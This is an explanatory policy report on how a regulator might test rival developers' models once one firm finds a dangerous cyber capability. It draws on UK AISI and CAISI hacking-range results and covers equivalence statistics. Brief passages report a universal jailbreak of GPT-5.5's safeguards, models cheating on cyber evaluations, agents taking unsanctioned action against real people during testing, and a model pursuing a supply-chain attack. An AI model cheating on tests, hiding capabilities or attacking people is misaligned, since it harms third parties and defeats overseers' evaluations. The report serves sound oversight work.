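# Testing rival developers' AI models after one developer crosses a dangerous-capability threshold

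## Why would a regulator test rival developers' models?

Companies that build the most advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test new models for abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, mainly helping with biological weapons, hacking, and automating AI research. Many of them have also published a safety framework, which describes how the company tests for these abilities and what it will do if it finds them. Most frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards or a pause. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey of twelve frameworks by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that nine contain capability thresholds, nine set conditions for holding back a release, and eight set conditions for halting development.

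Most thresholds are written descriptions. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, for example, covers a model that gives a person with basic relevant training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what that person could do with 2021 tools. OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing such a model. At its "Critical" level, it also requires them during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the ideal form as an "if-then" pair: if a measure of risk reaches a set level, the company must have a matching level of protection in place or pause. Its median score for twelve frameworks, judged against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, was 18%. Most companies use phrases like "may consider" where a pause would come.

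A threshold finding is a developer's or evaluator's conclusion that a model has reached a threshold, or that nobody can rule this out. The second form is common. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, "may meet" the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 under stricter protections while it was still working out whether the model needed them. By February 2026, Anthropic (2026) was reporting that confidently ruling out its threshold for automated AI research was becoming increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgement than it would like. These companies were examining their own models, with full access and the staff who built them, whereas an outsider examining a rival's model starts with less access and expertise.

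### One firm's finding and its rivals

A developer's framework binds only that developer. If it finds that its model has crossed a threshold and pauses, its competitors go on training and selling. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) warns that if one company paused while others continued without strong protections, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. This argument deserves some suspicion because it suits a company that would rather not pause. But the competitive incentive exists regardless of who describes it, and Google DeepMind's framework makes a similar point, that safeguards lose much of their social value unless the whole industry applies them.

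Existing law does little to make developers respond to a dangerous capability found in a rival's model. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and, as Stelling and colleagues note, allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, but a finding at one company creates no duty for the others.

In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls the company's steps voluntary and unilateral, and proposes legislation that would include testing, auditing and limits on how fast the whole frontier advances. He still thinks that stopping AI development is infeasible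 and undesirable. Any law of this kind needs a way to decide which companies it covers. Under Anthropic's policy, third parties would decide which developers must supply risk analyses and would try to spare smaller firms unnecessary work.

### Two ways to get it wrong

The simplest rule would halt every developer as soon as one of them found that its model had crossed the threshold. Some of the others may have models far below the threshold, and halting them would not improve safety. A regulator that tries to halt only the firms whose models have the capability can mistakenly halt a firm that lacks it or miss one that has it.

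Restricting a harmless firm hurts its customers as well as the firm itself, which loses sales and probably staff. It also hurts competition. A developer that is about to pause anyway would rather its rivals paused too, and a rule that halts everyone on its word lets it make them do so.

If a regulator fails to catch a rival whose model has also crossed the threshold, the first to suffer are the people whom the model helps someone to harm, who had no part in the decision. The developer that paused also suffers, because it loses customers to the rival. Over time, developers may become less willing to report that they have crossed a threshold, and the arrangement depends on those reports. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, report that Anthropic admitted its earlier policy gave it a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so would bring very costly safeguards or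 a pause. That reason would get stronger if a regulator regularly missed capable rivals.

A little arithmetic helps here. Let *p* be the probability that a rival's model has the capability, *H* the harm to expect from leaving such a model unbound, and *C* the cost of binding a firm whose model is harmless. Binding is the better bet when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

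If *H* is ten times *C*, the regulator should bind a firm when *p* is above one in eleven, or about 9%. A test is worth running only if its result could change that decision. Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival has the capability, and has a test that detects it in 80% of the models that have it and never gives a false alarm. A negative result lowers *p* to about 17%, which is still above 9%, so the regulator should bind the firm whatever the result. If the test detected 95% of capable models, a negative result would lower *p* to just under 5%, and the regulator should not bind the firm. These numbers are invented, and because *H* and *C* fall on different people, weighing them is a political choice as much as a calculation. Still, it seems generally true that the worse the harm, the better a test has to be before a negative result can justify not binding a firm.

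### Companies already judge their rivals

Developers judge their models' risk relative to competitors' models even without a regulator. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit, covers the thirteen safety frameworks that companies and laboratories had published by October 2025. At least six refer, openly or by implication, to competitors' models when defining how much risk a company's own model adds.

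| Company | How rivals' models entered its framework, as of October 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic | It might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures. It would then press the US government to regulate. |
| OpenAI | It could adjust its safeguards if it "rigorously" confirmed that a rival had a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It would have to say so publicly, stay more protective than the rival, and judge that overall risk did not meaningfully rise. |
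| Google DeepMind | It may relax security for a model whose abilities do not differ meaningfully from those of public models with weaker security. |
| Meta | A model reaches the critical threshold only if a given catastrophe would not occur without that particular model. |
| Microsoft | It weighs the help a model gives beyond existing tools, including models that anyone can download. |
| Amazon | It asks whether a model gives material help beyond public research and existing tools, which might include other models. |

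The first two are explicit escape clauses. The last two are much vaguer, and it is a stretch to read Amazon's as a rule about competitors. Williams and colleagues say only that it might involve comparisons with other models.

The clauses are based on the idea that a second dangerous model adds little danger if one is already available. To claim this honestly, a company has to establish that the rival's model has crossed a threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk. None of the frameworks explains how the company would establish any of these points.

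The company usually has only public material about the rival's capability: model cards (technical summaries that developers publish with a model), papers and press releases. These may be incomplete or exaggerated, and may rest on tests that cannot be compared. Companies sometimes collaborate on evaluations, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, but no framework makes that a condition. Safeguards are even harder to see from outside, because firms keep some of them confidential, the model's behaviour does not reveal all of them, and two firms can achieve the same protection with different techniques. Williams and colleagues also doubt that companies have rigorous ways of measuring even their own safeguards.

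In cases of deliberate misuse, the claim about total risk holds only if the would-be attacker knows about the more dangerous model, can easily switch to it, and gains nothing from using the two together. The GovAI paper considers the last condition unlikely, since models with different strengths can combine to do what neither does alone. For accidents, such as bad medical advice, harm grows with the number of people exposed, so a second careless company adds to it. And if one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, having two such models roughly doubles the chance that one escapes.

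A regulator that binds all capable firms could skip the last of these questions, because no firm would be lowering its safeguards. It would still have to answer the one about capability. A company seeking permission to relax its safeguards does harm when it overestimates a rival's capability, whereas a regulator deciding which firms to bind does more harm, on most views of the stakes, by underestimating a firm than by overestimating it. A company's estimate of a competitor is therefore poor evidence for a regulator, even when the company is sincere, because the company gains from finding its rivals dangerous. Under the old clauses that finding loosened the company's own duties, and under a shared rule it would slow its rivals down.

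### The "significant lead" condition

Since that brief appeared, Anthropic has made comparison with rivals part of its main commitments, where before it was only an exception. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged in *responsible scaling policy v3* that readers had easily taken the old policy for a promise to pause even if rivals did not, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. As Williams and Freund describe the change, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and reserve the right to lower them if rivals were lax, but now starts from more modest ones and goes further if rivals do or if it has a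 clear lead.

Under the July 2026 version of the policy, Anthropic will delay development and release if it has built, or is about to build, what it calls a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay lasts until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead". If instead it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that safety argument, it will match or exceed their protections, and delay until it does. The policy requires no delay in the case that worries most people, a close race in which some rivals are careless.

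"Highly capable" roughly means a model that could replace Anthropic's entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost, or one that has dramatically sped up AI progress. A biological-weapons finding does not trigger a pause under this clause, but Anthropic promises to maintain its existing protections against that risk whatever its rivals do. Anthropic can also pause when no clause requires it, and says it would strongly consider doing so.

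Under the lead condition, the company must judge models its competitors have not finished, which is harder than judging released ones. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies. OpenAI's clause on rivals may change, because the company was rewriting its whole framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

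### Why test, and who would do it

A regulator may reasonably want to test a rival's model directly for dangerous capabilities because easier ways of estimating them can mislead. The amount of computing used in training is an imperfect guide, since a developer with better methods can get the same ability from less of it. Published benchmark scores depend on how each company ran the test. Company statements are also a weak guide, because a company that could be halted has reason to understate its model's abilities to the regulator and to overstate them in its marketing.

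Two government bodies have done most of this work so far. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its current name in 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, also began as an AI safety institute. Both test models and publish research, but they have relied largely on developers' cooperation, which a regulator enforcing a pause could not count on. In 2026 they tested several companies' models for hacking ability after Anthropic's finding about its model Claude Mythos Preview.

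There are four reasons to doubt that such tests could support a binding decision. Results depend on the tester's skill, computing power and software, so a weak effort can make a dangerous model look safe. A finding about one company's model may not apply to a rival's, even if the two seem equally able in general. This doubt is strongest in biology, where the question is how much a model helps a person. Testing also takes time, and developers may replace a model before the tester has finished with it. Finally, a negative result may mean only that the tester missed a dangerous capability or that the model concealed it. In the example above, a test that missed one capable model in five was already too weak to clear any developer.

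## What happened when governments tested rivals for the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview?

No regulator appears to have tested rival developers' models to enforce a shared pause. The closest real case began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with an unusual ability to find software flaws and turn them into attacks. Anthropic did not release the model to the public but gave access to about 40 organisations, including the members of Project Glasswing, its security partnership. The company expected competitors to take another six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*.

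UK AISI tested Mythos Preview and, over the next eight months, ran many of the same tests on models from OpenAI and three Chinese developers, once jointly with CAISI. Nobody's permission to train or sell a model depended on the results, but a regulator that had to decide which of these companies to halt would have had roughly this evidence.

### What Mythos Preview did in April

UK AISI tests hacking in two ways. The simpler is the capture-the-flag task, in which a model must find a weakness in a small target system and use it to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The tasks have four levels of difficulty, from those a data analyst with little security knowledge might solve to expert tasks that usually require someone with ten years' experience. UK AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert tasks,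 which no model could complete before April 2025.

Real attacks link dozens of steps across many machines, so UK AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model attacks from beginning to end. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with network access but no passwords, and has to complete 32 steps, stealing credentials and moving from machine to machine until it controls the network. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model reads and writes.

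Mythos Preview was the first model to finish UK AISI's 32-step range. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, came next with an average of 16. Mythos Preview failed on UK AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which imitates an attack on an industrial control system. But it got stuck among the network's office computers, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

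These networks were easy targets because they had no active defenders and lacked common security tools, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. UK AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it had access to the network. UK AISI also expected the model to do better with more tokens, because its performance was still rising at the token limit. The model may therefore be more capable than the tests showed, though the results may overstate the danger to a well-defended company.

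### GPT-5.5 catches up in 23 days

UK AISI published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 30 April, just over three weeks after Anthropic's announcement. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts and, like Mythos Preview, reached about step 22 on average. On the expert tasks, it scored 71.4% against 68.6% for Mythos Preview, a difference within the margin of error, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The next two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored 52.4% and 48.6%. Like Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 got stuck in the office-computer part of Cooling Tower.

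UK AISI concluded that the jump was not confined to one model family, and that hacking ability was growing as a by-product of general gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. If that is right, a threshold finding at one company is a reason to suspect that other companies whose models are about as good overall have crossed the threshold too. But the evidence came from two models made by two of the world's richest developers. It shows that Anthropic's model was not a one-off, without establishing which other firms had models with the same ability.

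The timing also supports the doubts about developers' estimates of their rivals. A model like GPT-5.5 takes more than three weeks to build, so OpenAI must have finished it, or been close to finishing it, when Anthropic forecast a lead of at least six months. A regulator with the power to test unreleased models would have known more than Anthropic, which could not examine GPT-5.5 before its release.

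Anyone could use GPT-5.5 through ChatGPT, with safeguards meant to block harmful requests, while Mythos Preview stayed restricted. UK AISI's researchers tested those safeguards and took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a single method that got past them on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem in the version OpenAI provided stopped UK AISI from checking whether the final safeguards worked.

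The Decoder suggested that Anthropic could therefore have skipped the extra caution. I'm not sure that follows.

These results would equally support asking OpenAI to be more careful. The purpose of a shared rule would be to make that choice for both companies at once.

### Why the published figures disagree

Reports of these tests give different numbers for the same models. The largest change arose because UK AISI received a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview after its April report. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that this checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, twice as often as the first. It was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Anthropic gave the same checkpoint to its partners, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first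 AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

GPT-5.5 was level with the April version of Mythos Preview but looked clearly weaker than the May version, which had the same name. A regulator that wanted to bind every company whose model matched Mythos Preview would have had to specify which version it meant. Otherwise, OpenAI could have argued in May that GPT-5.5 no longer matched Mythos Preview, even though GPT-5.5 was no less dangerous than before.

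GPT-5.5's own score also changed, from 2 completed attempts in the April report to 3 in the May one, and UK AISI didn't explain why in its May post. It may have run the test again or tested a different version, and the published evidence doesn't show which. If it reran the test, one extra success in ten attempts is well within chance. The May post refers to "GPT-5.5", but The Decoder's description of the accompanying chart labels the model "GPT-5.5-Cyber", which seems to be the version with fewer restrictions that OpenAI offers to approved defenders.

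The expert-task score for Mythos Preview fell from 73% in UK AISI's April post to 68.6% in the comparison with GPT-5.5, but the drop may reflect only a few attempts. The four expert scores that The Decoder reported are consistent with 105 attempts per model: 75 successes for GPT-5.5, 72 for Mythos Preview, 55 for GPT-5.4 and 51 for Opus 4.7. UK AISI gave each model five attempts per task, so there were probably 21 expert tasks. Out of 105 attempts, 73% would be 77 successes, five more than Mythos Preview had in the later comparison. Repeating some attempts, or adding or removing a task or two, could produce that difference. UK AISI does change the task set, which had 95 tasks in the April comparison and 96 by July.

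By May, some of the tests could no longer distinguish between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. UK AISI had six tasks that it expected to take a human expert more than eight hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth every time once UK AISI lifted the limit. When two models both score near 100%, the test can't show whether one is far more capable than the other. UK AISI also reported in July that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so some successes may not reflect the skill that a task was meant to measure.

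### Could other models find what Mythos found?

UK AISI built the targets used in its tests. Anthropic based its case for restricting Mythos Preview more on what the model found in real software. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's testing work for Project Glasswing, said that in a few weeks partners had used the model to find "many thousands" of flaws that they estimated to be of high or critical severity. If other companies' models could find the same flaws, that would be direct evidence that those models had the same ability.

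The best independent comparison came from XBOW, a company that tests clients' security by attacking it, which had ten experts test Mythos Preview. The Decoder reported that the model missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it could also read the source code. In XBOW's chart, its odds of finding a flaw were about 11 to 1 (about 92%), compared with roughly 7.5 to 1 (about 88%) for GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview was also the only model that found flaws in the sandbox of V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome. Earlier models had produced only false alarms there.

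But XBOW also compared the models by cost. Anthropic had indicated that Mythos Preview might cost five times as much as an Opus model. Mythos Preview did better with the same number of tokens, but XBOW found that giving a GPT-5.5 agent more time often produced equal or better results for less money, which matters to an attacker. However, XBOW ran this comparison on its own benchmarks and did not ask GPT-5.5 to find the particular flaws that Glasswing partners had reported.

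A bolder claim is that a much smaller model can do as well. In *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, the security writer Schneier (2026) pointed readers to an analysis of a smaller, cheaper model. He called the model "just as good", though it needed more scaffolding (instructions, tools and structure) from the person prompting it. His short post does not describe that scaffolding, so it is unclear how dangerous the model is. If someone divided a program into parts and had the model check each one, an attacker could do the same, and the model would be dangerous. But if someone showed the model the faulty code and asked what was wrong with it, they had already done the hardest work. Flaws that Anthropic had already made public are also easier to find again, because the tester knows where to look.

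So the evidence for reproduction is limited. It supports the view that GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview, as UK AISI's results already suggested, but it doesn't show that small models had the same ability without expert help.

### How far behind were the open-weight models?

OpenAI and Anthropic keep control of their models and can restrict access or withdraw them. Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, which anyone can then download, run and modify. Users can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. The timing of a test therefore matters much more to a regulator when a model is open-weight, because a finding after publication comes too late to contain it.

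In July, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed ones. It used 70 of AISI's 96 capture-the-flag tasks to allow comparison with older results, and gave each model five attempts per task with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

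The gap was wider on The Last Ones. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the best hacking models of its time. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model but stalled at around step 11. UK AISI could not tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. The distinction matters because a user could partly make up for weak planning by directing the model, but would find it harder to make up for missing skill.

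UK AISI put the open models four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Neither open model had the hacking ability that Mythos Preview showed in April. On these figures, a regulator would have placed no obligations on either developer but would have warned that they might catch up before the end of the year. UK AISI avoided predicting this because its comparison did not show whether open models would repeat the sudden jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made.

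UK AISI also said that it had made no special effort to draw out the two models' abilities, so its results probably underestimated them slightly. It judged the size of the underestimate without testing it. An underestimate is more dangerous than an overestimate here, because people who download a model can spend months improving it and can run it cheaply. A full attempt at The Last Ones cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so someone with a weaker model could afford many more attempts.

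### Kimi K3: "significantly below", with one full attack

Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI tested the model together and reported their results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Of the tests in this case, this one most resembles what a regulator would do, because two governments examined a rival's model shortly after its release and compared it directly with the leading models.

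The agencies could run only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. One was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University that measures how far a model gets in turning each of 41 real vulnerabilities in the V8 engine into a working attack. The highest level is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 reached that level on none of the 41 tasks, while the best models reached it on an average of 20. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported average overall scores of 76.2% for the leading US models, 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 24.4% for GLM-5.2. The agencies had switched off the US models' safeguards for the test. Kimi K3's safeguards were on but did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

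The other test was The Last Ones. The table compares the result with the earlier ones, all from attempts limited to 100 million tokens.

| Results published | Model | Average step reached, of 32 | Completed attacks, of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 22 | 3 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | about 22 | 2 (3 in the May report) |
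| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | – | 6 |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 11 | none reported |
| July and August 2026 | Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 |
| July and August 2026 | Leading US models | 28.5 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

UK AISI and CAISI described Kimi K3 as "significantly below" the most recent frontier models, and these results support that. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, while the leading US models averaged 28.5. But those models had improved on the April frontier, and a regulator acting on Anthropic's April finding would need to know whether Kimi K3 had reached the April level. That gap was much smaller. The first Mythos Preview had averaged 22 steps and completed three attacks, while Kimi K3 completed one. Kimi K3 was already slightly ahead of Opus 4.6, which had been second in the April test.

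In April, UK AISI had inferred from three successes that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks if it had access to them. UK AISI and CAISI drew the same conclusion about Kimi K3 from a single success, in almost the same words. Their page, as updated on 12 August, adds that solving The Last Ones is "no longer exclusive to a small set of models", since four publicly released closed models had also done it. Kimi K3 crossed the threshold in July if completing such an attack once is enough, but not if the threshold requires doing so reliably or writing the most serious kind of exploit. Nobody had said beforehand which of these counted.

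The agencies reasonably called the assessment preliminary. They estimated Kimi K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone but used a wider range of tasks for the other models, so the estimate for Kimi K3 was more uncertain.

Kimi K3's results also suggest that hacking ability doesn't always come with general ability, since it did well on general benchmarks and poorly on exploits. The Decoder suggested that distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, might explain the gap. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Fable's answers would see few examples of that skill. The accusation is unproven, and Moonshot may just have put less effort into security work. Either way, a regulator that estimated hacking ability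 from general benchmark scores would have overestimated Kimi K3's.

### Zero Energy and the new leader

By the autumn, OpenAI had the model that worried people most. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finalised a voluntary framework in August for testing the hacking abilities of advanced US models. OpenAI made its finding about Astra the same month. Under OpenAI's own framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on "hardened targets" when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High.

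In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a security company that had helped build UK AISI's harder tasks, compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra averaged 100% on tasks in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and Sol averaged 85%. On evading detection, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. Irregular judged that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

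Testing had also become riskier for the testers. During one routine cyber evaluation, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. UK AISI later published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, which targets software that other organisations rely on. In October the institute announced changes to its own security, and it ran its next major test with the internet switched off.

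That test was Zero Energy, UK AISI's hardest cyber range so far. It imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research sections. SpecterOps, a US security company, helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no route planted by its designers for the attacker to find. The model's only instruction is to gain administrator control of the research section.

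UK AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* on 1 December 2026. Vishal Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end. An infrastructure fault cut one other GPT-6 Astra attempt short. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The Astra models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools, which UK AISI had not seen models do on its earlier ranges. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy.

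Several features of the test made the task easier than it would be in a real company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that no security team responded to the attack, the software lacked recent security updates, and UK AISI had turned off one important Windows protection because it did not work well in the simulation. A configuration mistake also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. The models had no passwords, but in effect they started inside the network, as models do in The Last Ones.

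These details bear on whether Astra has crossed OpenAI's Critical threshold. The models received only a general goal and devised new techniques to reach it, which closely fits the second half of OpenAI's definition. The remaining question is whether Zero Energy counts as a hardened target. UK AISI calls it hardened, while Irregular found that Astra had no success against targets Irregular considered fully hardened. Both tested GPT-6 Astra, so they probably disagree at least partly about what "hardened" means.

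On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated High, always failed, and the Astra models always succeeded. This clearly separates OpenAI's models from one another but doesn't show how they compare with rivals' models. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that the Astra models were far more capable than Mythos Preview at finding attack paths, but it was comparing Astra's results on Zero Energy with Mythos Preview's on a different test, The Last Ones. The claim may well be true, but UK AISI has published no Zero Energy result for Mythos Preview that would confirm it.

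### What is known about the other companies

UK AISI said on 1 December that it expected to test other companies' frontier models. No results seem to have appeared by 4 December. Until they do, anyone who wants to know whether Google or Anthropic has a model like Astra must rely mainly on what those companies publish.

In October, Google reported scores for Gemini 4 Carbon, a model it designed for software engineering and security. They include 88.2% on a test of finding vulnerabilities in real software and 54.8% on a test of determining whether vulnerabilities can be exploited, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026). Google ran these tests without safeguards, which is the right way to measure what a model can do, but they are not the tests that UK AISI and CAISI used on Kimi K3 or Astra. OpenAI claims that Astra scores 100% on ExploitBench,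 but it is unclear whether OpenAI used the same tasks and scoring as the Kimi K3 assessment. Google at first gave Carbon only to selected cyber defenders, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview. This suggests that Google thinks the model could be dangerous in the wrong hands, but it is not a finding that Carbon crossed a dangerous-capability threshold.

Google also published a long safety report on an earlier model, Gemini 4 Argon. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, took its summary to mean that Google could not rule out "various thresholds". He complained that he often could not tell what the scores meant, and even as a patient reader he could not draw a clear comparison from the report.

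Anthropic's Amodei wrote on 30 November that leading US companies are often only a few months apart and that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind, Barkha Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. He was describing overall AI ability, and his company's April forecast about hacking had proved inaccurate. Still, a gap of a few months between US companies fits what happened with GPT-5.5. If it holds, Google and Anthropic either have a model that can solve Zero Energy or will have one soon.

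Help Net Security reported that Peter Haigh, a senior NCSC official, expects open-weight models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027. He bases this on a lag of four to six months, slightly shorter than the range UK AISI published in July. His forecast relies on a trend that UK AISI had warned against applying to sudden jumps, so it is best read as a planning assumption.

When UK AISI tests rivals' models, it may not use the test that Astra passed. It plans to correct the configuration mistake, strengthen the isolation between parts of the network, and run Zero Energy from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. These changes are sensible, but they make the range harder. If a rival's model then fails, it may be weaker than Astra, or it may only have faced a harder test. UK AISI could find out which by running the Astra models again on the corrected version,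 or by testing the rivals' models on the uncorrected one.

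## What would count as having the same capability?

Suppose UK AISI runs Zero Energy on Google's best model and it succeeds in 8 of 12 attempts, while GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12. A regulator could take "the same capability" to mean that the two models score alike, that Google's model has also reached the threshold Astra crossed, or that it would do as much harm as Astra. These claims need different evidence, and only reaching the threshold is a good trigger for a shared pause.

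A similar score is a poor trigger because a rule that applied only to models scoring about the same as Mythos Preview would have missed any much stronger rival. Such a rule can also miss weaker models. If the first company's model cleared the threshold by a wide margin, a rival could score well below it and still be past the threshold.

It seems better to let capability decide which firms are bound, and to take safeguards into account when deciding what those firms must do. There is a decent case for using harm as the trigger instead, since harm is closer to what the public cares about. GPT-5.5, for example, scored much like the April version of Mythos Preview but was far more widely available. A trigger based on capability alone also binds careful and careless firms alike, which weakens the reward for being careful. But harm depends on safeguards, price, the number of users and whether anyone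 can download the model, and a regulator would have to measure all of these at every rival before it could bind any of them.

That leaves a one-sided question: is the rival's model at least this capable? It doesn't matter how far above the line the model is.

### Why "no significant difference" proves little

In April 2026, GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 3 of 10. The Decoder summarized UK AISI's findings as showing that GPT-5.5 performed on par with Mythos Preview. That may be true, but these 20 attempts are very weak evidence for it.

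An ordinary significance test assumes that two models are equally good and checks whether the results would be surprising if they were. With ten attempts each, only a large difference would be surprising. Mythos Preview succeeded 10 percentage points more often than GPT-5.5, but the 95% confidence interval (by Newcombe's method, which suits small samples) runs from GPT-5.5 being about 44 points worse to about 26 points better. The data therefore can't rule out a large difference in either direction.

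So the lack of a significant difference can mean that the models are alike or that the test included too few attempts. A regulator that treated it as proof of equal capability would judge more models equal if it ran fewer attempts. *Combining difference and equivalence test results in spatial maps*, a paper on statistical method, makes the general point that a non-significant result does not justify concluding that there is no difference.

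AI developers often make this mistake. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited 16 claims that a compressed model, a smaller and cheaper copy, was as good as the original. None stated beforehand how large a difference would still count as equivalent, and five reported too little for a reader to check the claim numerically. Singh notes that the claims might still be true.

### Testing for sameness properly

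Drug researchers met this problem long ago, for example when they wanted to show that a cheaper drug worked as well as an existing one. Their solution was to choose an equivalence margin, the largest difference that still counts as "the same", and make the tester prove that the real difference is smaller. Let *d* be the rival's true success rate minus the reference model's, and *m* the margin. An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the models differ:

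- Assumption to disprove: *d* ≤ −*m* or *d* ≥ *m*
- Conclusion if the data disprove it: −*m* < *d* < *m*

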